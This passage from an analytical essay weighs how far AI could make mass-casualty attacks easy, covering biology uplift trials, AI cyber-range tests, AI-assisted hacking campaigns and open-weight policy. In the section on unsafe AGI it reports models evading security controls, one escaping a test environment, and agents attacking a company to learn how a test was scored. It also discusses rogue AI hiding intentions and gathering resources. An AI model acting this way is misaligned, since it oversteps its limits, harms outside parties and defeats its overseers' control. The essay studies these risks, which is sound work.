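People's skill with AI can also improve with practice. An interviewee from an AI company said that a complete beginner might get little from a model but might do much better after six months of practice. A trial measures only what people can do with AI at the time, but a company that publishes a model's weights needs to know what people will be able to do with the model years later.

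As AI becomes part of search engines and ordinary software, it also gets harder to find a comparison group that works without it, and easier for participants to cheat. Four people in Active Site's internet group admitted using AI occasionally, but excluding them didn't change the conclusions. One interviewee compared judging each new model against the last to the frog in slowly heated water, which doesn't notice the gradual change.

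Laboratory trials are also too slow to keep up with new AI models. The novices in the Active Site trial finished in August 2025, and the results came out in February 2026. Researchers can give a new model a written test straight away, but to repeat a laboratory trial they have to recruit and pay a new group of people.

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) argues that researchers should stop looking for statistically significant effects and instead describe in detail how AI changes what people do. The later analysis of the Active Site trial supports this, because the notebooks were far more informative than the totals. But estimates of risk also need numbers, because a description can show that people with AI ask better questions, but not whether they are 10 per cent or ten times more likely to succeed.

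### What developers say about their own models

AI companies have to make decisions before such evidence is available. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write in the *International AI Safety Report* that several companies released models with extra safeguards in 2025 because tests could not rule out meaningful help to novices trying to develop biological weapons. The safeguards were a precaution and do not show that the models gave such help.

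Anthropic's statements in 2026 were more worrying, particularly about skilled users. Zhang reports that in February the company could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 would help "moderately-resourced state programs" develop weapons of mass destruction. In June, Anthropic judged that its Mythos 5 model could significantly help well-resourced attackers if it had no safeguards. Anthropic also sets thresholds, which are levels of ability at which its own rules require stronger protection. It judged that Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, had reached the threshold for help with known chemical and biological weapons, but not the higher one for novel weapons.

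Anthropic based these judgements about its own products on tests that it chose and has only partly published. A company has a commercial reason to find that its model is safe enough to sell, which makes an admission of danger more credible than reassurance. But a reputation for building powerful models can also attract customers and investors. Outsiders often can't check such claims. Three of the 16 studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed with their interviewees will probably never be published because of commercial secrecy or security concerns.

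Anthropic's judgements are compatible with the Active Site trial. They concern much newer models, and for Opus 4.6 and Mythos 5 Anthropic was considering organizations that already have skilled staff. A model can save a trained team months of reading even if it gives little help to a student who has never worked in a laboratory. The fact that a model has reached a threshold also does not show that anyone has used it to complete a weapon.

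### Robots and contract laboratories

If physical work is what stops novices, a machine that did the work for them would matter more than a better adviser. In February 2026, OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks reported that GPT-5 had controlled a robotic laboratory. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks build an autonomous lab* describes how the model designed batches of experiments, software checked that the robots could run them, and the model received the measurements before designing the next batch. In six rounds over six months, the system tested more than 36,000 mixtures for making a harmless fluorescent protein and cut the protein's cost from $698 to $422 per gram.

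People still did a lot of the work. In *A team of scientists and GPT-5 beat a protein cost benchmark* (Buntz, 2026), Ginkgo's co-founder Reshma Shetty says that humans chose the problem, the goal and the limits within which GPT-5 could design experiments. They also prepared and loaded the materials. The biggest improvement came in the third round, when the team gave GPT-5 internet access and data-analysis tools. The team also improved two of the ingredients in that round, so nobody can say how much of the improvement was due to the AI.

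The task suited a machine well because it needed thousands of small variations on one reaction, and an instrument could measure each result as a number. Projects that involve many different kinds of work, or that depend on noticing when something looks wrong, are harder to automate. The robots belonged to a specialized company with a large laboratory and its own engineers.

So far, AI has changed laboratory work much less than office work. *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* (Hall, September 2026) describes a study by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT, which found that researchers use AI a lot but get less help from it in the laboratory. R&D World's *For AI co-scientists to scale, scientists have to trust them* cites a spring 2026 survey of 300 industry leaders, in which 54 per cent saw AI delivering value in reports to regulators and only 1 per cent in the wet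 lab.

Access to automated laboratories is getting easier, though. According to R&D World, Ginkgo launched a service in March 2026 in which a scientist describes an experiment in ordinary language and an AI agent immediately gives a price for running it on the company's robots. A customer needs much less manual skill, because the provider would do some of the work that the weapons scientists Ben Ouagrham-Gormley studied spent years learning.

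But the provider also learns what the customer wants to do. Like a cloud company that rents out chips, it can check who its customers are, refuse a suspicious order and report it. Aum Shinrikyo did its biological work on its own properties, where no outsider had to approve it. As long as automated laboratories are expensive and belong to a few companies, they could replace the need for skill with the need for a company's permission. The protection this provides depends on how carefully the companies check.

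### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

Companies that make DNA to order can also refuse orders. To screen an order, a company compares the requested sequence with those of known dangerous organisms and toxins, and checks that the customer is a real person or institution with a legitimate reason for the order. Members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group founded in 2009, have agreed to do both.

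Screening can stop someone with no legitimate reason from buying genetic material that matches a known threat. It also deters people who don't want to give their names, and leaves a record for investigators. It is probably most useful against novices, who have no employer or scientific record to support their request.

Screening by DNA companies doesn't depend on the AI developer, so removing the safeguards from an open-weight model doesn't change it. Better advice can't replace the material either. Screening is a little like the control on plutonium, although screening is a rule that companies apply, whereas plutonium is hard to make because of physics. Bostrom's proposed bottleneck in DNA synthesis would extend this idea.

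The trials of novices don't test whether people can obtain the materials, because the researchers supply them. The success rates in the Active Site trial are therefore higher than they would be for people who also had to obtain everything themselves, even if they attracted no police attention.

### Novices and trained groups

*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* compares how AI could help different users. People acting alone gain mainly information and help with problems, but they still lack expertise and have to do the physical work themselves. Organized groups can do more with the same information because they can combine their members' skills and equipment. State programmes may gain least in relative terms because they already know so much, but even a small improvement could have large effects when added to specialist staff and advanced laboratories. Insiders are a separate danger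 because they already have access that outsiders would have to pass a check to get.

The earlier formula shows how these differences affect the total risk. Suppose there are 1,000 trained groups, whose attempts each have a 1 in 100 chance of success, and a million novices, whose attempts each have a 1 in a million chance. If 1 in 10,000 of the groups and 1 in 10,000 of the novices make an attempt each year, the chance of at least one success in ten years is about 1 per cent for the trained groups and about 0.1 per cent for the novices.

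If AI makes the trained groups five times as likely to succeed, their figure rises to about 5 per cent. If it helps the novices by a factor of 1.4, as in the Active Site estimate, theirs rises only to 0.14 per cent. AI would have to make the novices 50 times as likely to succeed before they posed as much risk as trained groups with AI help. But if AI ever made a million novices as capable as trained groups are now, the formula would give about ten successes in ten years. These numbers are invented, but in any similar case, helping trained groups increases the risk sooner, while helping novices could eventually increase it much more.

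The kind of AI help that matters for "easy nukes" depends on the weapon. If each weapon destroys one city, the trained groups with a motive to use it are too few to devastate civilization. AI would have to make novices capable, and the best trial so far suggests that the models of 2025 fell far short of that. If a single release could kill billions, helping a few trained groups would be enough, so weak results with novices would be little reassurance.

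In Bostrom's "moderately easy bio-doom" scenario, five semi-skilled people have a year, in which they could work perhaps 10,000 hours in total. Each participant in the Active Site trial worked alone and had 156 hours. Nobody has published a laboratory trial of how much AI helps a small, partly trained team with a year to practise, which is the group that matters most for Bostrom's scenario.

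## Routes that need no laboratory: cyberattack and unsafe AGI

A cyberattacker doesn't need to grow organisms or order DNA, though taking control of a computer doesn't by itself kill anyone. If a model can break into a computer network, its user can launch an attack from a rented server and try again the same day if it fails. An AGI acting against its owner's wishes could do this without any human attacker.

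### What models can do to a test network

In The Last Ones, AISI's 32-step simulated attack, the attacker starts with access to a small, weakly defended network and must take it over completely. AISI reports that in April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to succeed, in 3 of 10 attempts, and that it completed 22 steps on average. In May, a newer version succeeded in 6 of 10. That improvement could be luck, because if the two versions were equally good, the newer one would still do at least this much better almost one time in five.

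AISI then built harder tests with advice from the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the British government's authority on computer security. The hardest, Zero Energy, imitates the network of a company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI spent five months designing, building and securing it, and did not deliberately include a route for an attacker to find. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models broke in on every completed run, whereas the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI had predicted no model released in 2026 would succeed.

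GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts at AISI's hardened cyber range, and the fastest took a little over five hours and cost about $50. Its median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). Given only a goal, the models formed hypotheses about the network, tested them and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen models do in its earlier simulations.

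The test was easier than a real attack. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, and nobody was defending the network, although automatic protection was running. A standard Windows protection was off because it didn't work well in the simulation, and a configuration mistake gave the models a better starting position than intended. The network was also small and used no cloud services, which is unusual today. Peter Haigh of the NCSC said the result doesn't prove AI can reliably break into any well-protected organization or evade a capable security team. But he also said the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*.

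AISI calls its result a lower bound, since the models could do better with a bigger budget or human guidance. If open-weight models stay six to seven months behind in cyber skills, one as good as GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, would be available to download in spring 2027.

These skills could also speed up the spread of AI itself. Like the company in the simulation, AI developers do sensitive commercial research. The RAND report on protecting model weights assumed that a criminal syndicate would spend about $1 million and several months on an attack. A typical GPT-6.2 Astra run took less than a day and cost a few hundred dollars at most. The comparison is loose because a leading AI company has a security team and better defences than Zero Energy. Still, small groups that now have to wait for someone to publish a model might become able to steal one.

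### Recorded misuse

On 29 October 2026, the security company CrowdStrike reported that a Chinese-linked group it calls Vapor Panda had used AI to attack more than 200 organizations in at least 14 countries within 11 days. The targets included foreign ministries, telephone companies and American firms in the defence, semiconductor and nuclear industries. The group used ARTEX, a freely available program that gives a language model hacking tools and divides an attack into tasks for several AI agents. It ran ARTEX mainly on a DeepSeek model.

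It isn't clear how many of the attacks succeeded. CrowdStrike confirmed further activity by the attackers inside nine organizations. According to The Vanguard USA's *CrowdStrike* (2026), the company also told the news site CyberScoop that about 140 targets were compromised, but this figure includes cases in which it had only moderate confidence.

A person controlled the operation throughout. According to iTnews' *ARTEX AI hacking framework spreads to another China-linked group*, a Google researcher said there was no evidence yet of hacking with no human involved. The AI mainly made the operation faster. CrowdStrike said a person at a keyboard typically issues up to 40 commands an hour, but it saw more than 1,500 with ARTEX. The earlier formula assumes that a capable group rarely makes an attempt, but here AI let an existing group make far more attempts.

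AI also appears to help smaller attackers. CrowdStrike thinks one person in China was probably behind earlier ARTEX attacks on South Korean financial institutions, and Google has seen extortion gangs use the program since late August. Its developer withdrew the code in October because of the misuse, but copies still circulate.

Hackers don't need the best available model. TeamT5, a Taiwanese research company, said in August that Chinese state-linked groups had more than doubled their attacks after they began using DeepSeek and other open models, according to NDTV's *Chinese Hackers Use DeepSeek To Scale Up Cyberattacks, Researchers Say*. TeamT5 had recorded no attacks with the more capable Kimi K3, which it thought was too expensive for hackers to run.

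CrowdStrike counted about 45 attacks by AI agents in September and 126 in the part of October before its report came out. Part of the increase may come from investigators learning what to look for, and CrowdStrike sells protection against such attacks. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) mentions recent AI-assisted attacks on the Canadian government, the European Commission and Britain's Department for Work and Pensions, some of whose online services were down for days. So far, the recorded harm is stolen information and interrupted services.

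### The encryption warnings

Encryption scrambles information so that only someone with the right key can read it. ABC News' *AI models from Anthropic, OpenAI find weaknesses* (2026) explains that it protects online banking, private messages, hospital records and critical infrastructure. On 2 December 2026, the US National Security Agency (NSA) warned that AI companies had privately disclosed weaknesses in some of the encryption now in use. The agency told operators of sensitive military and intelligence networks to speed up their move to newer encryption methods immediately.

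Three days later, OpenAI and Anthropic said their researchers had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics, so they have always existed. The companies said the findings were not an immediate threat to the public.

On the same day, the NSA warned of a "significant threat" in its own statement and said in a joint statement with two other US agencies that there was no "immediate and widespread threat". Steve Povolny of the security company Exabeam, quoted in ITPro's *Confused by warnings?*, thinks the statements are about different questions. Good encryption still works today, but adversaries are already collecting encrypted data, hoping to read it later. The danger therefore depends on how long the information has to stay secret.

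Outsiders can't judge how serious the discovery is, because neither the companies nor the government has said which systems it affects. Matthew Prince, whose internet company Cloudflare received a briefing, advised people to assume that it affects anything using RSA or elliptic-curve cryptography, according to Hindustan Times' *A quiet warning behind Big AI's sudden rush to upgrade internet encryption*. Those methods protect much of the internet.

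This case resembles Szilard's problem in Bostrom's story more closely than anything else AI has produced. A mathematical weakness can be written down and copied, and using it may require no scarce material. Two companies found weaknesses independently, so others may too. The government also had to urge people to act quickly without giving them the details, and rivals can learn from the warning that a weakness exists. The physicists in the Nth Country Experiment also had the advantage of knowing that success was possible.

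Organizations can replace their encryption, whereas nobody can give up metal. The US standards agency finalized new encryption methods in 2024 that rest on different mathematics, but the change is slow. American and British authorities had aimed to finish by the start of 2031, while OpenAI and Anthropic now plan to move their own systems by mid-2027. The joint statement predicts that criminals and hostile states will acquire similar AI capabilities, according to The Paypers' *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography*. The new methods may not be permanent either, since Anthropic published separate theoretical results that week on the kind of mathematics they use.

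### From intrusion to deaths

No known cyberattack has killed a large number of people. The WannaCry attack of 2017 led English hospitals to cancel an estimated 19,000 appointments, but researchers at Imperial College London found no increase in deaths. The economists McGlave, Neprash and Nikpay estimated that ransomware attacks on American hospitals from 2016 to 2021 killed between 42 and 67 patients on Medicare, the government insurance programme mainly for older people. The full toll was probably higher, because the estimate excludes other patients. In December 2015, hackers cut off electricity to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine, but engineers restored it within about six hours by operating equipment by hand.

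An attack on the power grid could do more harm than one on a single hospital or company, because water supplies, fuel pumps, refrigeration and payments all depend on electricity. The length of the outage matters as much as its size. Most hospitals have generators and most households have some food, so a few hours without power kills few people. After several weeks, generators run short of fuel, and water treatment and food deliveries may fail too.

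Hurricane Maria gives a rough idea of what a long power failure can do. It wrecked Puerto Rico's electricity grid in September 2017, and some homes had no power for almost a year. Researchers at George Washington University estimated that there were 2,975 more deaths than normal by the end of February 2018, or about 0.09 per cent of the population. The storm itself caused some of those deaths. An attack with the same death rate worldwide would kill about 7 million people. It would be the worst attack in history, but the death toll would be less than a hundredth of Bostrom's threshold.

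A worldwide failure could be much deadlier than this suggests, because Puerto Rico received food, fuel and engineers from outside. If every country lost power together, nobody could send help, and people would begin to starve when food stocks ran out. But such a failure would be much harder to cause. A hurricane destroys pylons and cables, whereas after a cyberattack engineers can often disconnect the infected computers and restart the equipment. An attacker would have to keep many countries' grids down for months while their operators worked to restore them. AISI's tests have no human defenders, so they provide very little evidence about whether an attacker could do this.

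Power stations and waterworks also differ from one another, so an attack that stops one may not stop the next. AI could reduce this protection by making attacks easy to adapt to each target. Shared software reduces it too, because a flaw in a widely used program can expose thousands of organizations at once, as WannaCry showed. Malicious software would then be more like a self-spreading disease than a bomb, because one successful attack could do as much damage as many separate ones.

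Cyberattacks are also far from reaching Bostrom's economic threshold, a halving of world output that lasts more than a decade. NotPetya, a destructive attack in 2017 that spread from Ukraine to companies around the world, caused about $10 billion in damage, according to the White House. World output is now roughly $110 trillion a year, so halving it would cost as much as 5,500 such attacks every year.

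An intrusion could also kill indirectly. An intruder might help start a war by putting false information into the warning system of a nuclear-armed state. One attack might be enough, but only if officials believed the information and acted on it. An intruder might also steal research that is useful for a biological weapon, though somebody would still have to do the laboratory work.

### Bergal's scenario

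Writing for the research group AI Impacts, Bergal (2020), in *AGI in a vulnerable world*, describes a future in which a very large number of people can build a dangerous AGI before anyone can build a safe one. She thinks this is particularly likely under four conditions:

- Building a safe AGI is considerably harder than building an unsafe one.
- Progress depends more on software than on computing power.
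- Individuals' computing power grows quickly, and unsafe AGI turns out to be a more straightforward extension of existing techniques than safe AGI is.
- Organizations can't keep their software secret for long, because their security is poor or because other people will go as far as extortion to get it.

In 2020, large organizations made most of the advances in AI, but smaller teams soon reproduced impressive results with far fewer resources. Researchers also expected to publish their work, so a company that became secretive might struggle to recruit them. Bergal imagined what would happen if these conditions continued up to AGI. She was unsure whether the scenario was distinct from others, but thought people had paid it less attention than arms races among a few developers.

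Her conditions have held only partly since then. Leading companies now publish much less about their methods, and computing power still limits who can train the best models. But her scenario no longer depends on many people each building an AGI, because one developer could publish the weights of an unsafe system for anyone else to download.

### Why carelessness is enough

An owner of an unsafe AGI might want only to make money or finish some research. He might give the system access to his bank account and the internet, ignore a warning, and leave it running overnight.

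Suppose a million people have an AGI, and each year 100 of them use it for an attack and 100,000 are careless with it. If each careless owner has a one-in-a-million chance per year of setting off a catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe in ten years is 63 per cent. To pose the same risk, each attacker would need a one-in-a-thousand chance per year of causing one. These numbers are invented, but they show how carelessness could pose a greater risk than deliberate attacks if careless owners far outnumber attackers, even if each careless owner is very unlikely to cause a catastrophe.

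However, the calculation assumes that each owner's chance of making a disastrous mistake is independent. Copies of the same model have the same flaws, and if the copies are all harmless, making more adds no risk. The developer is also likely to run the model first and on the largest scale, so it could cause the disaster before anyone else had a copy. The spread of AGI adds most to the danger when precautions work but are expensive or inconvenient, because a careful company might take them and a careless owner might not.

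### What the argument assumes

The first assumption is about alignment, which means making an AI system's goals match what its developers intend. So many people would be dangerous only if ordinary training at least sometimes produces harmful goals and the remedy is unavailable or easy to skip. If safe and unsafe systems were about equally easy to build, nearly everyone would choose the safe one, and only malicious people would remain a problem.

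Some evidence suggests that models can cause harm nobody asked for. The journalists Ding and Anderson report that models from Anthropic and OpenAI got around security controls and attacked outside websites in the summer of 2026. Kimi K3 also broke out of one of AISI's testing environments, though it didn't try to enter other companies' websites. METR investigated an attack by hundreds of OpenAI's agents on the AI company Hugging Face during a test of hacking skill. It concluded that the main purpose of the attack seemed to be to find out how the test was scored. Nobody involved wanted to harm Hugging Face, and OpenAI had far more safety staff than most future owners of an AGI would have.

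The argument also assumes that an unsafe system could work for long periods without human help and continue after its owner noticed the problem. GPT-6.2 Astra's runs in Zero Energy lasted about 15 hours, but AISI supplied the computers and could have ended any run. To survive outside its developer's control, a system would have to pay for computers or keep stolen ones, and avoid discovery for months.

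The third assumption is that the system could get enough resources to grow. At the price assumed earlier, renting chips for one copy of a model as large as Kimi K3 would cost around $420,000 a year. A system that earned or stole enough money could grow, but the chips' owners would probably notice if it ran tens of thousands of copies. Smaller models would make growth easier.

Even with enough chips, an unsafe AGI would need a way to cause mass death. With a cyberattack, it would face the same difficulty of keeping essential services down for months. To spread a disease, it would have to pay people or trick them into doing the physical work, or order the work from an automated laboratory. Unsafe AGI therefore doesn't depend on finding one of the few people who want to cause mass death, but it may still need a laboratory.

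### Could larger systems contain it?

One reply is that better-resourced systems could defend against a small rogue one. A large company could run tens of thousands of copies of a model for every rogue copy, and would probably have a newer model. Its systems could repair software flaws before the rogue system found them, and help investigators trace suspicious payments or rented chips.

This reply works only if the large systems are themselves safe. In Bergal's main scenario nobody can yet build a safe AGI, so thousands of copies of another unsafe system would offer little protection. The owners would also have to use their systems to protect everyone else, which might earn them no money. The law might forbid this, since finding a rogue system could mean searching other people's computers.

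In her second scenario, someone builds a safe AGI first, but its defensive advantage is too small to protect the world from unsafe ones built soon afterwards. This could happen if offence dominates, meaning that causing damage takes far fewer resources than preventing it. In that case, having more computing power than the attacker might not be enough.

For example, suppose 10,000 rogue systems each attempt one attack and the defenders stop 99.9 per cent of them, so about ten succeed. The defence has worked very well if each success shuts down a company's network for a week, but it has failed completely if a single success can release a disease that kills billions.

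Defenders' greater resources probably help most against attacks on software. A defender who finds a flaw first can send a fix to millions of computers within days, much faster than people could be protected from a new pathogen, although some owners will be slow to install it. Defenders also have time to find a rogue system if it must gather chips and money before it becomes dangerous, but they may get no warning if it needs only a single successful attack.

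## Whether defence and restrictions can keep pace

When a closed model gains a dangerous ability, most attackers have to wait until they can get a model that matches it. Defenders can use that time to prepare, but recent tests of cyber skills suggest that somebody publishes comparable weights after only about four to seven months. Governments and companies can try to lengthen the delay or do more to prepare during it.

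### How long defenders need

Let L be the time until attackers can get the model, and A the time they then need to carry out an attack. Defenders need a time r to recognize the danger and a time D to put a defence in place. If r + D is longer than L + A, the first attacks come before the defence is ready.

Suppose L is six months, r is two months and D is twelve months. A hacker who can attack on the day he downloads the model has eight months before the defence is ready. A group that needs another year of laboratory work would finish four months after the defence was ready, unless it had started the work earlier with an older model. A lag that is long enough to defend against the slower attack can therefore be far too short for the faster one.

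Recognizing the danger can use up the time available to respond to it. Active Site's laboratory trial took eight months from start to published results. If a trial like that found a large effect, open-weight models might already have caught up with the models it tested by the time the results were published.

Some past cases give an idea of D:

| Defence | Time it took |
|---|---|
| Software fix for the flaw that WannaCry used | Ready two months before the attack |
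| First authorized COVID-19 vaccine with full trial results | Almost 11 months after scientists published the virus's genome |
| At least one vaccine dose for half the world's people | About 22 months after the genome |
| The European Union's AI Act | More than three years from proposal to entry into force |

A company can often write a software fix within the window, but getting everyone to install it can take much longer. The WannaCry attack spread even though a fix was available, because many computer owners had not installed it. Vaccines and laws have taken longer than the window, although governments can move much faster when they use powers they already have.

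### Controls on chips, weights and access

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes keeping dangerous AI from terrorists much as governments keep uranium and chemical weapon ingredients from them. Governments would track advanced AI chips, stop smugglers and perhaps require chips to report their location. Developers would protect the weights of their best models from theft. Companies that run models for customers would detect and refuse malicious requests, as DNA synthesis companies do with suspicious orders.

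These controls could work even between rivals, because no government wants terrorists to have such weapons. They don't have to work perfectly to be useful. By the earlier calculation, cutting a group's training budget to a tenth would delay it by 1.7 years, several times as long as the present open-weight lag.

Once a model's weights are published, better security and access checks cannot stop a group from using them. The remaining option is to control chips, but a few dozen rented chips can run even a very large model. Hendrycks and colleagues say that open-weight AI increases the risk, and they list coordination between countries among the "wicked" problems that no technical fix can solve.

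Cryptography is a discouraging precedent for controls on software. For about thirty years after the Second World War, American and British intelligence agencies did most of the advanced work on codes, and few outsiders had the computers to compete. In the 1970s, American academics published methods, including RSA, that let strangers communicate secretly without first sharing a key. British government mathematicians had discovered the same ideas a few years earlier and kept them secret.

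The United States classed strong encryption as a weapon and restricted its export. But by the early 1990s home computers were fast enough to run RSA, and in 1991 the programmer Phil Zimmermann released PGP, a free encryption program that soon spread abroad over the internet. By 2000 the government had lifted most of its restrictions. The controls failed because outsiders could discover encryption methods themselves, run them on cheap computers and copy the software for free.

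AI is developing in the same direction, but it has further to go. RSA fits on a page of a textbook, whereas training a leading model still takes data centres that governments can find. The agencies also kept their advantage for decades, and even a ten-year delay would give defenders far more time than they have now. The consequences of failure are more worrying with AI, however. Encryption mainly protects people, so the public benefited when the controls collapsed, but people would have much less reason to welcome the spread of a model that could design weapons.

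### Resilience

Helen Toner, a researcher at Georgetown University and former OpenAI board member, argues in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025) that governments would need ever more intrusive controls to stop an AI ability from spreading, because each ability keeps getting cheaper to achieve. She proposes treating a dangerous ability's first appearance as a warning that many people will soon have it, and using the time before they do, which she calls an "adaptation buffer", to make society harder to attack.

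The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a similar case in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). A request for a persuasive email usually doesn't show whether the user is a salesman or a fraudster, and the harm depends on what the user does with the email. They would therefore put the main defences outside the model, such as in email filters. They also think society becomes fragile if it relies on nonproliferation, which a single leak can defeat.

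Such defences work whichever model the attacker uses, and many are useful even if nobody uses AI to attack. Better outbreak detection would help against natural diseases, and patched software keeps out ordinary criminals.

However, some attacks may favour the attacker too much for this to work. Besides nuclear explosions, a fast-spreading disease is a hard case. Suppose 100 people catch a new disease and the number infected doubles every week, unchecked. After about 23 weeks, a billion people would have caught it. The first COVID-19 vaccine took twice that long to be authorized. The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, which funds vaccine research, wants to be able to produce a vaccine within 100 days. By then about two million people would have caught this disease, and manufacturers would still have to make and deliver billions of doses.

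Slowing the disease would help more. If masks, cleaner indoor air and quarantines stretched the doubling time to three weeks, it would take about 16 months to reach a billion infections. Governments can stockpile masks and improve ventilation before a dangerous model appears and before they know which disease is coming, though this means spending money on a disaster that hasn't happened.

### Waiting for a small disaster

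Scott Alexander doubts that defence and restrictions will keep pace. In *Open Questions On Open Weights* (August 2026), he argues that the public hates to prepare for a threat but reacts strongly, perhaps too strongly, after it happens. He thinks campaigners who demanded a ban on open weights now would use up their influence and probably lose. He would rather they made an honest prediction and saved their efforts for dangers that give no warning. His main example is a takeover by a superintelligent AI, which would hide its intentions until it was ready.

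He thinks misuse by people will start small. AI will make bioterrorism twice as effective before it makes it a thousand times more effective, so a campaign of anthrax letters that would have killed one person will kill two. He expects the government to panic at that point and ban everything. Criminals with AI might do billions of dollars of damage by hacking, but he thinks the government would act long before the internet collapsed.

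Alexander thinks the best counterargument to his own position is that bioterrorism is so rare, and AI is improving so fast, that nobody might attempt an attack while AI's effect grows from twofold to a thousandfold. That takes about nine doublings. If the effect doubled every four months, which is only an illustration, the growth would take three years. The 28 biological attacks in 35 years that Binder counts imply an average of 2.4 attacks in that time, and a 9 per cent chance of none. But few of those attacks would have changed government policy. If only one in ten were alarming enough to do so, the chance of getting no warning would be 79 per cent.

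Alexander expects AI to make attacks more frequent, and replies that hacking alone should be enough to get people's attention. This has some support from 2026, when several Chinese developers reduced their models' hacking abilities after months of AI-assisted attacks and government warnings.

A ban after the first incident also can't recall the models that people have already downloaded. Alexander points out that the owner of an open-weight model can use it but can't build leading models himself, so a ban could still keep him from getting later, more dangerous ones. This works if danger increases gradually from one release to the next, but not if a single release takes attackers from harmless attempts to a disease that kills billions, because no smaller incident would come first to prompt a ban.

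### The case for openness

Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter that American technology companies published on 24 July, opposes restrictions on open-weight models. More than 200 companies and other organizations signed it, including Amazon, Google, Meta, Nvidia and OpenAI. The signatories accept that developers lose control of weights once they publish them, and that modified versions are hard to trace. But they argue that when attackers use advanced AI, defenders need models of comparable ability, and that many independent teams will find more flaws than one company would. They also argue that if everyone depended on a few closed models, a break-in or a hidden fault at one company could affect all users.

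Alexander, who is neutral about open weights, adds the argument that they protect liberty, because people who can only rent AI have to obey the company that owns it, and only an open-weight model can belong to its user.

Many of the signatories would also profit from openness. Hindustan Times' *Don't close the doors on open-weight AI* points out that Nvidia sells more chips if many small companies build AI. Anthropic didn't sign. Its chief executive rejects a ban but wants chip controls, compulsory safety tests and action against distillation. The newspaper notes that these measures favour companies that already have a lot of computing power, such as Anthropic.

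The argument that open models help defenders is strongest for software. A hospital that can't afford the best closed model could use an open one to look for flaws in its own network. At least one company that deals with the misuse of open models also sees a use for them in defence. CrowdStrike signed the letter, and three months later it reported the wave of attacks that hackers had run mainly on a DeepSeek model. The argument is weaker for disease, because having the attacker's model doesn't give a hospital a vaccine. The letter discusses cyberattacks but never mentions biological weapons.

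In *The Open-Weight Paradox*, Gomes argues that restrictions can make the danger harder to see. Most countries can't train a leading model, so open weights are one of their few ways to have advanced AI of their own. If governments cut off access without offering a supervised alternative, he expects users to turn to foreign providers, smuggled chips and models on private computers. Keeping weights private also doesn't guarantee that safeguards will hold. Gomes cites a study in which researchers used OpenAI's own customization service to remove the safeguards from one of its closed models, with ten training examples and for less than $0.20. OpenAI can change or close that service, but a developer can't stop people from customizing a model once its weights are published.

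Gomes proposes building the controls into chips, which could prove what kind of work they were doing and limit large jobs that lacked such proof. An international body would oversee the system, somewhat as the International Atomic Energy Agency inspects nuclear facilities. These controls could affect even people who had removed a model's own safeguards. But Gomes acknowledges that the chips already in use lack these features, and that a system that checks what people run on their computers could threaten their privacy.

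### Preventive policing and global governance

Bostrom considers much more intrusive measures. He argues that civilization would need real-time surveillance of everyone in the world to be able to handle any technology that gives individuals the power of mass destruction. In some cases the surveillance would have to be in place before anyone invented the technology. As an extreme example, he imagines everyone wearing a "freedom tag" with cameras and microphones. Software would look for suspicious activity in the recordings, and officials would intervene when it found some. Every country would have to take part, because attackers could otherwise work wherever nobody was watching.

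He thinks that even people who distrust government surveillance would presumably accept much more of it if nothing else could prevent the occasional destruction of whole regions. He leaves open whether the world should build such a surveillance system, because other considerations weigh against it. A government that could see everything might use its power to crush its opponents, and if the system were global, they would have nowhere to escape.

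Even a very accurate surveillance system would flag many innocent people. Suppose 8,000 of the world's 8 billion people are planning an attack, and the system detects 99.9 per cent of them but also wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of everyone else. It would flag about 8 million innocent people, a thousand for every plotter, and would miss eight plotters. Civilization would survive if each of the eight destroyed a city, but if one of them released a disease that killed billions, the surveillance would have failed despite severely restricting liberty.

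Bostrom also suggests narrower measures for biology, such as background checks on staff in some laboratories and licences for amateur biologists. These would restrict freedom much less, but they only work against dangers that somebody has foreseen.

### New restrictions in China

The Atlantic Council's *The best AI you can own is Chinese* finds that the strongest open-weight models have come from Chinese laboratories since 2025, so China's policy now has the most influence on how soon a new ability spreads through open release. Cheung and Wang (2026), in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*, explain that open release helps China make up for its shortage of computing power and gives its chipmakers models to work with. But they expect the government to settle on a tiered system, in which companies freely publish basic models, frontier models must pass a security review,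 and the most sensitive models stay in China.

In July 2026, the Chinese government was sending mixed signals about open AI models. The day after Moonshot released Kimi K3, President Xi Jinping gave a speech calling on countries to seize a "rare, historic opportunity to encourage open-source", but he also warned about AI (The Wire China, *Can China Keep Its AI Open*, 2026). Little more than a week before the speech, Reuters had reported that the Commerce Ministry had met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limiting foreign access to their best models. The strictest option was a ban on public release, according to the Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2026).

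On 16 October, two Chinese ministries published draft export controls. Colville, in *CAICT Warns of a Robotics Bubble*, lists what the draft would prohibit outright, including AI that is very good at carrying out cyberattacks, escaping from test environments or copying itself. Other frontier models would need an export licence if they met any one of three conditions:

- They have at least two trillion parameters.
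- Their training took at least 10^26 operations.
- They rank in the world's top ten on measures such as performance or usage.

By 20 October, no Chinese model was thought to have reached the training limit, and the largest had used about a fifth of that amount, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026). Four models exceeded the size limit. The draft exempts technology that is already public, so companies have a reason to publish their largest models before the rules become final. Until then, exporters of the listed technologies have to register with the ministry.

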